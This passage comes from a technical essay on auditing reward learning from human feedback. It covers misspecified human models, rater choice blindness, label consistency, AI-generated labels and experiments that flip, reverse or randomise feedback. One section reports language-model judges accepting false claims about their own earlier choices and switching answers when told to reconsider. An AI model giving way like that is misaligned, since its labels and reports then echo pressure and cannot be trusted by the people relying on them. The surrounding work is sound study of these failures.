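The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different errors and different sets of rewards. Hong and colleagues bound the distance between reward parameters, which is small for preferences of 0.01 and −0.01 even though Skalse and Abate's measure treats them as opposites. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward fits best, which excludes the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate's results about discounting depend on. In the experiments, the learner had to infer only one number in the reward, so it could not have inferred a detour worth 900 points now and −1,000 later.

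Such knowledge is a very strong reward prior. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might remove some of their counterexamples, provided the true reward stays in the set. This is a good reason to vary the reward prior along with the human model when refitting. If the results are stable only under a strict reward prior, the stability comes from that prior, not the behaviour. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on their limit when its conditions fail could make a catastrophic error without knowing it.

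### What a correct model gains

*Human irrationality* compares a correct model of a biased person with the default assumption of noisy rationality. The researchers simulated people with various biases in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible rewards. They scored the learner by −log P, where P is the final probability it gave the true reward, so lower scores are better. A learner that gave all 64 rewards equal probability would score 4.16. The default model sometimes did worse than a learner that ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. This can happen when a learner becomes confident in the wrong reward. For example, a learner that gives the true reward a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9.

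In one case, a person walked to a small reward nearby because they didn't look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. Under the default model, this choice is evidence that the small reward is worth nearly as much to them as the large one.

The correct model did much better, and a roughly correct one was often enough. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong degree often beat the default. So did assuming that a person had a low discount factor when they planned only a few steps ahead. Worst-case theorems don't rule this out, because these results are averages over a limited set of rewards.

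Some biased people revealed more about their rewards than perfectly rational people did, provided the learner modelled them correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic much the same way under all four, so the behaviour carried almost no information. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, which supplied about one of the two bits needed to identify the reward. In the random environments, every bias tested except a form of loss aversion had some setting that made people more informative than rational people. All of these people were simulated, partly because nobody knows a real person's true reward well enough to score the learner against it.

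### Options the person never noticed

A human model also includes a choice set, the options the learner believes the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper buying peanuts. The shop sells an expensive pack with flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer pack with more peanuts, but the shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that believes the shopper considered both packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

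Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that the shopper values the flashy pack two points above the plain one or two points below it. With β = 1, the shopper would buy the flashy pack with 88% probability in the first case and 12% in the second, so seeing that purchase once moves the odds to 7.4 to 1 in favour of the first. Ten identical shopping trips would raise them to about 485 million to 1. With the correct choice set, the purchase would be certain in both cases, and the odds would stay even.

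Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing routes through grids containing lava, and varied both the routes the person had and the routes the robot assumed they had. They measured loss as how much worse the robot did than one that knew the person's actual routes. When both sets contained the best route, the average loss was 0.04 if the robot's set was too small and −0.04 if it was too large, so assuming too many options helped slightly. When only the robot's set contained the best route and the person also had routes the robot didn't know about, the average loss rose to 2.06 and the largest loss was 24.7. In that case, the person's choice could be the worst route in the robot's set, which led the robot to infer the opposite of the person's true preferences. When the robot's set included all of the person's routes plus the best route, which the person lacked, the average loss was only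 0.23.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large choice set. This makes the most harmful combination less likely, but it wouldn't help in the peanut example, where the robot's set is already too large. Refitting with both larger and smaller sets is safer. Comparisons between two chatbot answers avoid part of the problem because the investigator knows which answers the rater saw, though the rater may still have missed an error in one of them.

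### People who are still learning

A model that assumes fixed tastes also goes wrong when people are still finding out what they like. Suppose a viewer picks a thriller over a comedy in 25 of their first 50 choices and in 40 of the next 50. A noisy-choice model that pools all 100 choices puts thrillers 0.62 points ahead. If the investigator assumes that the viewer was still learning at first and uses only the later choices, the lead is 1.39 points. The investigator can run both fits, but a difference between them doesn't prove that the viewer was learning, because the viewer's tastes may have changed.

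Abdel Sadek and colleagues' stronger assumption is that the viewer's estimates become accurate over time. They also pool all the choices and rely on the later ones to outweigh the early ones. Their limit on the error applies only after the person has tried every option at least once, and it grows as the rarest option becomes rarer. If that option is chosen 1% of the time, the limit is 50 times as large as if it were chosen half the time. This matters because people tend to stop choosing what they have learned to dislike.

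### Choosing the models

The size of the spread depends on which models the investigator includes. Including a planner that always seeks what it dislikes would make almost any spread enormous. Five versions of noisy rationality that differed only in β would produce no spread in the ranking of policies. The simulations in *Human irrationality* suggest varying the kind of bias before its degree. Experiments on human behaviour can supply a range for the degree, although Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary considerably.

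The investigator should also test how well each model predicts behaviour that wasn't used to fit it. This can rule out a model that predicts much worse than the others, but it can't be used to choose among the rest, as the experiment by Shah and colleagues showed.

All the models may lead to the same recommended policy because they share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that the human data determined the recommendation. Patient, short-sighted and hyperbolic models of the peanut shopper would all imply a liking for the flashy pack if they were all built on the assumption that the shopper had seen both packs. Adding more models with that assumption would make the agreement look stronger without testing the assumption. The investigator should list what the models have in common and add at least one that drops each doubtful assumption, such as a model of a shopper who noticed only one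 pack. If the conclusion then changes, watching more of the same purchases won't show which model is right, but putting the plain pack in front of the shopper might.

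## Checking that the data carry a stable human judgement

Fitting the same choices with several human models assumes that the choices reflect the raters' views. A reward model can follow its data closely even when the data reflect something else. Suppose an investigator replaces one set of comparisons with another and the reward model's rankings change a great deal. This large data effect may not come from the people who made the comparisons, because the two sets may differ mainly in the wording of the question, or many of the labels in one set may have come from a chatbot. Tests that change the data or the learner can't detect this, so the check on the data has to come first.

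### Choice blindness

When researchers ask people to choose between two faces and then secretly swap the chosen face for the other, most people don't notice, and many explain a choice they never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether it also affects people who compare chatbot answers.

Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each of them to choose between the answers in 20 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset. After 10 of the choices, Wu showed them a single answer, described it as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain why it was better. In four of these 10 cases, it was actually the answer they had rejected. People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One participant, shown a rejected answer about why people associate the planet Venus with Lucifer, the "morning star",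 praised it as specific and accurate, although it implied that the sun appears in the night sky.

People described the answer on the page, as this participant did, in only 42 of the 200 cases. In 69 they described something from the answer they had really chosen, and in 71 their explanations were too vague to tell. Language models did most of this sorting. Nine participants noticed the swaps but didn't object to any of them at the time, and described them only in a questionnaire afterwards.

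The experiment is good evidence that a written justification doesn't confirm what a person chose or why. It is much weaker evidence about whether the choices themselves are stable. Each person chose before the swap, and an ordinary labelling project would have recorded that choice correctly. Nobody judged the same pair twice, so the choices could have been perfectly stable, and Wu leaves that question to future work. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But this figure compares different people, and lasting differences in taste would lower it, as inconsistency would.

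In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) propose a promising way to make labels more informative, which is to derive principles from people's stated reasons as well as their choices. A bare choice is compatible with many reasons. In one of their examples, a user announces "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and a rater prefers the longer of two polite replies. A learner might conclude that the rater likes detail, but the rater wrote that the shorter reply sounded dismissive. Given Wu's result on choice blindness, an investigator should check such reasons before relying on them, for example by testing whether they predict the same person's choices on new pairs.

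### The same trick on AI judges

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't clearly avoid the problem. Wu gave 200 pairs to each of fifteen language models, asked them to choose and explain, and then calmly told them that they had preferred the other answer. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. The models' first replies were still available in the conversation. When Wu initially asked for a choice without an explanation, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still detected almost every false claim.

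Open disagreement had a much larger effect. Wu correctly told the models which answer they had chosen, but added that the other was much better and that they should reconsider. Among the thirteen models for which this test ran properly, the median model switched to the other answer 91.4% of the time.

The models included GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the exact rates may be out of date. A project that asks a judge for one label and never replies wouldn't have either problem. The results matter more when the judge can see someone else's opinion, because its label may repeat that opinion.

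### Answers without a preference behind them

Wu's participants may have had real preferences and explained them badly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels reflect no preference. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a chatbot with a reward model.) They cite survey research from the 1960s in which people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers.

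They looked for similar cases in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies. They found 44 in which one person had given the same reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and sorted them into four kinds.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example from PRISM | Share of the 44 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view, but the task demands an answer | 10, 50 and 100 for the same friendly reply to "Hello" | 57% |
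| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 32% |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | 9% |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A real view that is still forming | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement | 2% |

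The researchers looked only at inconsistent scores, so the percentages don't show how common each kind is in the whole dataset. The categories also depend on the researchers' own judgement of which replies a person could reasonably have a view about. They saw no basis for a preference about greetings and thanks, so they unsurprisingly classed all 18 inconsistencies of that type as non-attitudes.

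The distinction still matters because each kind calls for a different response. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight. They would use constructed preferences with caution while improving the question, and would fix the task or screen the raters to deal with artefacts.

They also studied the effect of wording, using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were. One researcher identified three pairs of requests that seemed to ask for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, a person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. For a harmless pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of people differed by that much. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Some raters may have seen a real difference between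 the paired requests.

Removing inconsistent raters can change the results. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's harm ratings varied within a topic, relative to that person's ratings overall. The more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and using only their ratings reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. But requests on the same topic can differ in severity, so a careful rater who distinguishes between them would also look inconsistent by this measure. Asking raters the same question more than once is a fairer test.

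### Running the audit

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's questions, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in a different session. Repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each adds only $250 to a bill of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but even 20 give only a rough estimate for an individual. If someone's true self-agreement rate is 70%, the standard error with 20 repeats is about 10 points, which is barely enough precision to distinguish them from someone who guesses. Pooling the repeats by type of question gives a more precise figure.

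Some of the repeats should reverse the order of the answers. A person who always picks the answer on the left will agree with themselves every time if the order stays the same and never if it is reversed. Wu cites a classic experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason.

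Other repeats should change the wording but stay close in meaning. "Is this response helpful?" can become "Does this response assist the user effectively?", but "Is this response accurate?" shouldn't become "Is this response accurate and complete?", because that adds a requirement. A person can pass all these tests and still misunderstand the question. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent, as will someone who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Interviewing a few raters is a better way to find such differences.

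The next step is to separate disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person. Anonymous votes can't do this, as the earlier example of raters who favoured honesty or kindness showed. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add a further possibility, which is that people have no preference and pick an answer only because the form requires one. Repeating the question to the same people identifies the lasting split through a simple relation:

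disagreement between two people − disagreement of one person with themselves = τ / 2

Here τ measures lasting differences between people. It is 0 if everyone has the same chance of picking each answer and 1 if people split into two equal camps that always give opposite answers. If two different people disagree 45% of the time and the same person contradicts their earlier choice 32% of the time, τ is 0.26. Repeating a question can't distinguish random choice from having no preference, because both produce 50/50 answers, but offering an "about the same" or "can't judge" option can. The calculation assumes that people answer afresh each time, so τ will be too high if they remember their first answer.

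People who disagree with each other can still be consistent in their own judgements. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. Their agreement about meaning was only 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet when they saw the same pairs again in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. Averaging their ratings would hide these fairly stable differences of opinion.

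### How inconsistency limits the learner

Suppose a person compares the same two answers on two occasions and each time has a probability q, at least one half, of picking their usual favourite. They make the same choice twice with probability

a = q² + (1 − q)²

No learner can predict a single choice with accuracy better than q, since the best it can do is name the usual favourite every time. Solving for q gives

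q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If people repeat their choices 68% of the time and are equally unsure about every pair, the best possible accuracy is 80%. At the other extreme, they might be certain about 36% of the pairs and choose at random for the rest. They would still repeat 68% of their choices, but the best possible accuracy would fall to 68%. The true limit must lie between these two figures.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides data for this calculation. Participants compared two chatbot answers to each of their own questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later.

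| Original preference | Same answer preferred again | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 59–71% |
| Strong | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 74–85% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 68–80% |

The researchers' own reward model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences correctly. Compared with the limits in the table, it may have missed anywhere from almost nothing to about 12 points, rather than the 27 or so points that a comparison with 100% would suggest. The range is approximate, because the 73.9% has a standard error of at least 6 points, and anyone who switched to "about the same" would have counted as changing sides. The model also had to predict the choices of people it hadn't trained on, so differences between people could lower its limit further.

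A learner can discover what people usually prefer even when single choices are noisy. If q is 80%, the majority of 25 independent choices will almost always match the favourite. But if q is close to 50%, there is hardly any preference to find, and the learner's ranking of that pair will depend mostly on its prior. This problem may not show up in accuracy figures, since Wu found in a separate experiment that accuracy can stay almost the same while a substantial share of the labels becomes wrong.

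### Labels and answers that a model wrote

A language model can give the same label every time, so perfect consistency may mean that no person was involved. An investigator therefore needs to know who or what wrote each prompt, answer and label.

This can be hard to check even for a well-documented dataset. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe a collection of 40 million preference pairs, of which they used 26 million to train a family of reward models. In the first stage, people checked a small set of labels, which the researchers used mainly to test the reward model and to guide the language models that labelled its training pairs. The researchers counted a label as human annotation even if the person had consulted AI assistants, as long as the person made the final decision. The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs with no human annotation. If the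 reward model was confident about a pair's existing label, the pair stayed in without another check. This filter favours labels that match what the reward model has already learned.

The reward models scored very well on standard tests, but in the study with personal information they matched people's choices only 58.8% of the time on average. Always guessing the more common choice would have done about as well. The automatic judges in that study also favoured personalised answers much more often than the users did. These results don't prove that machine labels caused the problem, since the task was unlike most of the training data. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) reports a similar gap between AI preferences and the answers that people engage with on online platforms. Engagement is an imperfect measure of what people value, but the comparison shows that AI judges can be consistent without matching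 people's behaviour.

Model suggestions can also influence human raters. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to tag the themes in quotes from community discussions. Some saw tags suggested by GPT-4 or Llama. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but did make them more confident and moved their tags strongly towards the model's. The models then looked more accurate when the researchers graded them against those tags. To avoid this, a project can save each person's answer before showing any suggestion.

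Raters may also use a chatbot without telling anyone. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) points out that a label of "A" or "B" has no writing style to reveal this. It proposes scoring workers on how much information their answers add beyond what language models would give for the same tasks.

A project that openly uses a model to label data can at least store the steps that led to each label. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) have a language model classify specific features of a prompt and its answers, then use fixed rules to turn those features into a preference. Anyone can recompute the preference from the stored features without running the model again. This makes mistakes easier to locate, but someone still has to check whether the model classified the features correctly.

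### What the raters are there to do

Even when labels are stable and fully human, how a faithful learner should use them also depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three accounts of that role. On the extension account, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider. On the evidence account, raters help the designers find out a fact or what a community thinks. On the authority account, raters represent the public and have a right to influence the system, so their verdict gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree with it.

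Coyne finds all three in published work. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early chatbot model, OpenAI wrote "we are aligning to our preferences", meaning the researchers' preferences, and it selected raters partly for their agreement with the researchers. Anthropic's researchers that year mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and Coyne reads this as treating the raters as a source of evidence. Jury learning, in which the developer decides which groups should determine a verdict and in what proportions, is closer to the authority account.

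Suppose 75% of raters call an answer harmful, 25% call it harmless, and both groups keep to their judgements when asked again. The raters' role determines what the learner should reproduce.

| Raters' role | How to read the 25% | What a faithful learner reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Mistakes about what the designers want | The designers' verdict, even against most raters |
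| Giving evidence about a fact | Probably mistakes about the fact | The true answer, for which the majority is evidence |
| Giving evidence about a community | Part of the community's opinion | The 75–25 split |
| Exercising authority | Votes for the losing side | The outcome of a fair procedure, such as majority rule |

For questions of fact, a majority vote can be more reliable than the individual raters. If five raters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. This gain disappears if they all share the same misconception.

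The right way to audit the data also depends on the raters' role. Checking raters against the designers' own labels makes sense on the extension account, but it would defeat the purpose of consulting a community. Removing inconsistent raters may improve evidence about a fact, but on the authority account it takes away people's votes. It also changes the result if the less consistent raters are more lenient about harm, as Ghafouri and colleagues found.

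Many projects never tell raters which role they have. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but the instructions didn't make clear whether to apply the company's standards, the community's or their own. Coyne suspects that instructions like these partly explain why raters often disagree. If so, raters who seem to disagree about an answer may be judging it by different standards, and rewriting the instructions could help more than collecting more labels.

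Coyne recommends separating the questions put to raters and choosing the raters' role for each one. Raters could give evidence about whether a medical dose is correct and what their community finds offensive. They could have the authority to decide how a chatbot handles political controversies, and on tone they could apply the designers' preferences. An investigator would then, for example, compare the reward model with expert answers on doses, and with how a representative sample of the community divides over what is offensive.

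## Replacing, reversing and randomising the feedback

Once an investigator knows that the labels reflect a stable judgement, the next step is to measure the data effect by changing the labels and retraining with everything else unchanged. The easiest change, which needs no new raters, is to use a script to flip some of the pairs at random, so that the rejected answer becomes the chosen one.

### Flipping some of the labels

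Wu, who ran the choice blindness experiment, also trained reward models on 160,800 public comparisons from Anthropic, with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels flipped. Some models started from DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters, and others from Gemma-2-2B, which has two billion. Wu ran each condition with three to five seeds and tested every model on 8,552 comparisons with unflipped labels.

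Accuracy hardly fell at first. The DeBERTa models lost 0.9 points with 10% of the labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. They fell to chance only at 50%, a loss of 17.4 points. The reward margin, the chosen answer's average lead over the rejected one, shrank much sooner. On the curves Wu fitted, it had halved when 16.3% of the labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

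Many individual rankings also changed, even though accuracy stayed fairly steady. With 30% of the labels flipped, the DeBERTa models ranked 20.4% of the test pairs differently from the models trained on clean labels. Since accuracy fell by only 4.5 points, about 12% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 8% from wrong to right. Some of these changes are ordinary disagreement between seeds, which the investigator should subtract first.

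Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, had already concluded that flipping labels does little harm until 30% to 40% of them are flipped. They used four public datasets and starting models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. Their figures are less reassuring. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy, but guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model with a peak accuracy of 70% that kept 78.9% of it would be 55% accurate, losing about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

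The 78.9% came from Llama 2 7B on the Anthropic comparisons. The chat version of the model kept 92.7% on the same data. Meta had trained the chat version on part of that dataset, so it may have retained what it learned from the clean labels. If so, its robustness did come from the prior, but from a part that earlier raters had supplied.

### Why robustness to flips is not prior dominance

If flipping nearly a third of the labels barely changes a reward model's accuracy, it may seem that the labels never mattered much. But a learner with no prior at all would behave in the same way. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. After a script flips 30% of their labels, the share favouring A is

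0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

The majority still favours A, so a learner that only followed the labels would still rank A first, but its margin would shrink because the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.49. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it doesn't reflect the smaller margin.

In general, if a share p of people prefer A and the script flips a share f of the labels, the majority's distance from 50% shrinks by a constant factor:

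p′ − ½ = (1 − 2f) × (p − ½)

If a fraction f of the labels is flipped, a learner needs about 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many labels to detect a slight majority. Flipping 30% therefore does roughly as much damage as throwing away 84%.

| Labels flipped | An 80% preference becomes | Log-odds | Equivalent share of clean labels | Accuracy lost by Wu's DeBERTa models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 100% | – |
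| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 64% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 36% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 16% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% | 17.4 points |

Losing 84% of a preference dataset often reduces accuracy only slightly, because many of the pairs are redundant. Shen and colleagues found that even on SafeRLHF, the dataset where extra data helped most, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by only 2.4% to 4.7%. Going from 16% of the data to all of it takes about 2.6 doublings, so the calculation predicts that flipping 30% of the labels should reduce accuracy by 6% to 12%. The actual reduction on that dataset was 6% to 15%. This is a rough check, but it suggests that redundancy in the data explains most of the robustness to flipped labels.

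The calculation fits the margins less well. A reward model that matched the labels' log-odds exactly would lose half its margin by the time 25% of the labels were flipped, but Gemma did not lose half until 32.6% were flipped. Margins evidently depend on how a network trains as well as on the labels, which is a reason not to compare them between architectures.

Flips can still reveal a prior if the investigator looks at individual pairs. Suppose the prior favours B by 0.6 points and the learner ends up halfway between the prior and the labels. With clean labels, it scores A higher by (1.39 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.39. With 30% flips, the difference is (0.49 − 0.6) / 2 = −0.06, so B ranks first even though most of the labels still favour A. The investigator can check whether such a switch is noise by repeating the experiment with different random flips. Rankings that switch the same way every time point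 to a pull from the prior, while those that switch only sometimes probably reflect noise.

Which labels are wrong also matters. Wu compared flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins (the clear-cut pairs) with flipping those on the 30% with the smallest (the close calls). Flipping the clear-cut pairs left the reward signal largely intact and changed 23% of DeBERTa's rankings, while flipping the close calls nearly destroyed the signal and changed 40%. Raters tend to make mistakes on close calls, so tests with random flips may understate the harm of real mistakes.

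### Training on labels that carry no information

When 50% of the labels are flipped at random, they contain no information about what anyone prefers. Ordinary reward models trained on them perform no better than chance, as Wu's did, and results in other studies are similar.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used labels on a seven-point scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and replaced some with random points on the scale instead of flipping them. A random point favours the wrong answer only three times in seven, so replacing half the labels reverses about 21% of them, and replacing all of them is comparable to Wu's 50%. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 75.7% with half the labels replaced and to 53.2% with all replaced. On RM-Bench, a harder test, it fell from 65.4% to 62.9% and then 45.2%.

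They also moved every label one step up or down at random. This changes how strong a preference looks and can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it never reverses one. RewardBench accuracy stayed at 84.6%, so accuracy depended much more on the direction of people's preferences than on their exact strength.

A fall to chance under random labels shows that the model's accuracy on these tests came from the original labels. The starting model could still have leanings, because leanings unrelated to the test answers would also produce a score near 50%. With all labels random, Afsharrad and colleagues' model got 66.8% on RewardBench's reasoning questions and 44.1% on its difficult chat questions. This could reflect a leaning in the starting model, or it could be luck, since the reasoning score had already moved between 61.9% and 80.4% at lower levels of random noise. Training a dozen models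 on different random labels would show which, because only a leaning would keep appearing.

Wu found that with 50% of the labels flipped, the scores still followed the length of the answers, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Wu contrasts this with 0.16 for the clean model, but that figure is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The Pearson correlation peaked at 0.29 with 30% flipped and was 0.15 with 50% flipped. The ordering by length is clear, but the rise from 0.16 to 0.39 is partly due to the change of measure. The correlation also pools answers to different prompts, and no comparison determines how those answers should score relative to each other.

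A reward model that starts with some ability to judge can recover from flipped feedback. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that writes an assessment of each answer before scoring it. With half the preference labels flipped, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model fell to chance. The judge's accuracy also dropped, but then recovered. Jian and colleagues credit averaging several judgements and a ranking ability that the judge kept from earlier fine-tuning. The second explanation is plausible, since one of their starting models, Qwen3-8B, scored 78.1% on RewardBench before any reward training. Writing assessments wasn't enough by itself, because a more standard judge that compared answers in pairs still collapsed. The earlier fine-tuning had also used preference pairs, so the ability that survived came partly from older preference data.

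### Reversing every label

Reversing all the labels keeps the information in them and changes only which answer in each pair is marked as better. Let r be the score of the originally chosen answer minus the score of the originally rejected one. The usual loss for the pair is −log σ(r). Reversing the label flips the sign of r, so the loss becomes −log σ(−r).

Suppose training also applies a symmetric penalty, meaning one that treats r and −r alike, such as a penalty on the square of the score gap. Then the whole objective after the reversal, evaluated at r, equals the original objective evaluated at −r. If the best gap was r\* before, it is −r\* afterwards. All the learned gaps change sign, and

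(gap with original labels + gap with reversed labels) / 2 = 0

A result other than zero reveals a fixed pull, which is a preference for one answer that stays the same whatever the labels are. Squared loss gives the simplest illustration. Give the label the value +1 or −1, let the prior mean be 0.6, and weight the two equally, so that the learner minimises

(r − label)² + (r − 0.6)²

The best r is the average of the label and the prior mean, which is 0.8 with the original label and −0.2 with the reversed one. Half the sum of these two values, 0.3, is the pull. Half their difference, 0.5, is the part that follows the label. The pull is smaller than the prior mean because the prior has only half the weight.

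The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't exactly separate the effect of the feedback from that of the learner's assumptions. With a penalty of (r − 0.6)²/2, the two gaps are 0.89 and 0.08, and half their sum is 0.49. The test still detects the pull and its direction, but the measured size of the pull depends on the shape of the loss.

For a policy trained with a KL penalty, the division is exact. In the earlier example with β = 1, training cut the share of blunt answers from 90% to 77%. With the scores reversed, training raises the share to 96%. The log-odds for 77% and 96% are 1.20 and 3.20, and their average is 2.20, which corresponds to 90%, the starting model's share without any reward.

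The test misses bias in how the learner generalises. In the earlier example, the developer's raters mostly chose the shorter answer, and the starting model represented short answers as similar to blunt ones. Training on the original labels makes the reward model favour bluntness, and training on the reversed labels makes it favour tact. Half the sum is zero, and half the difference looks like a pure data effect, even though the raters only expressed a view about length and the link between length and bluntness came from the starting model in both cases. A reward model that ranked "Love" first with the original labels and last with the reversed ones would also pass the test, even if no rater had considered love.

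For an ordinary reward model, this blind spot covers almost everything. The final layer is new and usually starts with small random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative. Changing the sign of those weights and reversing the labels produces the same training run with every score negated. Half the sum must therefore average to zero over many seeds, whatever the starting model has learned. The test is more useful for learners that start with preferences, such as a policy, a language model judge, or a reward model trained further from an earlier one.

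The same symmetry matters when interpreting the ordering by length in Wu's experiment. Reversing a random set of labels gives another random set, so over many runs a network with a new final layer should rank the longest answers first about as often as the shortest. A positive correlation between length and score in a few runs is therefore weak evidence of a built-in bias towards long answers. It does suggest that the scores can easily come to depend on length, in either direction.

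Labels that record the strength of a preference need one more condition. The lead that people call "slightly better" must be the same size as the deficit they call "slightly worse". Afsharrad and colleagues prove that when people are symmetric in this way, the cut-offs between the grades must mirror each other. In their experiments, a model that assumed this usually did better than one that didn't, so the condition seems reasonable for that kind of data.

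The flipping experiments by Wu and by Jian and colleagues stop at 50%, so none of them is a reversal test. The closest results appear in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards. In one experiment, researchers negated the written criteria that a judge applied, and the trained model's score fell from 23.4 to 2.9. In another, models learning to write code collapsed once the rewards were wrong more often than right. Both results show that the learners responded to reversed feedback. To find a fixed pull, the researchers would also have needed to compare how the two versions of a model treated the same answers.

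### Swapping one group of raters for another

Reversed labels describe preferences that probably no group of people holds. A more realistic test has two groups label the same pairs and trains one reward model on each group's labels. How much the data can affect the reward models depends on how much the groups differ, so the investigator should measure that first. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other prefer the blunt answer, their log-odds are 0.41 and −0.41, a difference of 0.81. If the gap between the two answers' scores differs by 0.2 from one reward model to the other, the models have reproduced about a quarter of the disagreement. Repeating the test with two random halves of a single group shows how much the gap varies by chance.

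If two groups agree on nearly everything, swapping their feedback cannot show whether it affects what the learner learns. Real groups can differ enough for a useful test, as the more and less consistent raters in Ghafouri and colleagues' study did.

One small experiment shows how hard a negative result can be to interpret. Four copies of a language model with half a billion parameters each learned from raters in a different country (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico), using about 600 preference pairs from everyday conversations with no political content. The copies then answered opinion surveys that people in all four countries had taken. None was reliably closer to its own raters' country than to the others, and all four were closest to American and British opinion. The American and British copies differed slightly in punctuation and vocabulary, but a classifier could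 hardly tell their writing apart.

The starting model's opinions may have outweighed the raters' preferences, or the 600 preferences about everyday conversations may have contained almost no information about political opinions. The raters had also held different conversations, so the prompts and answers changed along with the people. A better design would give all the groups the same pairs and add a positive control, such as pairs that directly concern some of the survey questions. If those pairs shifted the model's opinions and the everyday ones didn't, the everyday pairs were uninformative. If even the direct pairs had no effect, it would be much more likely that the starting model's opinions had dominated.

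### Random rewards as a placebo

Giving a random reward shows how much of the change during training would have happened without any information from the feedback. The random reward can serve as a placebo, which drug trials use because some patients get better whatever is in the pill.

The best-known results come from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often 16. Training raises the probability of answers that receive more reward than the group's average and lowers the probability of the others. In the placebo version, a coin toss decides each reward, so a wrong answer is as likely to be rewarded as a right one.

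Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, by 21.4 points on the MATH-500 test. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Without the random-reward comparison, a developer would have credited the feedback with all 29.1 points, although only 7.7 of them depended on which answers were right. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. The Qwen model's gains largely vanished on problems from the 2025 AIME competition.

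### The dispute over why random rewards help

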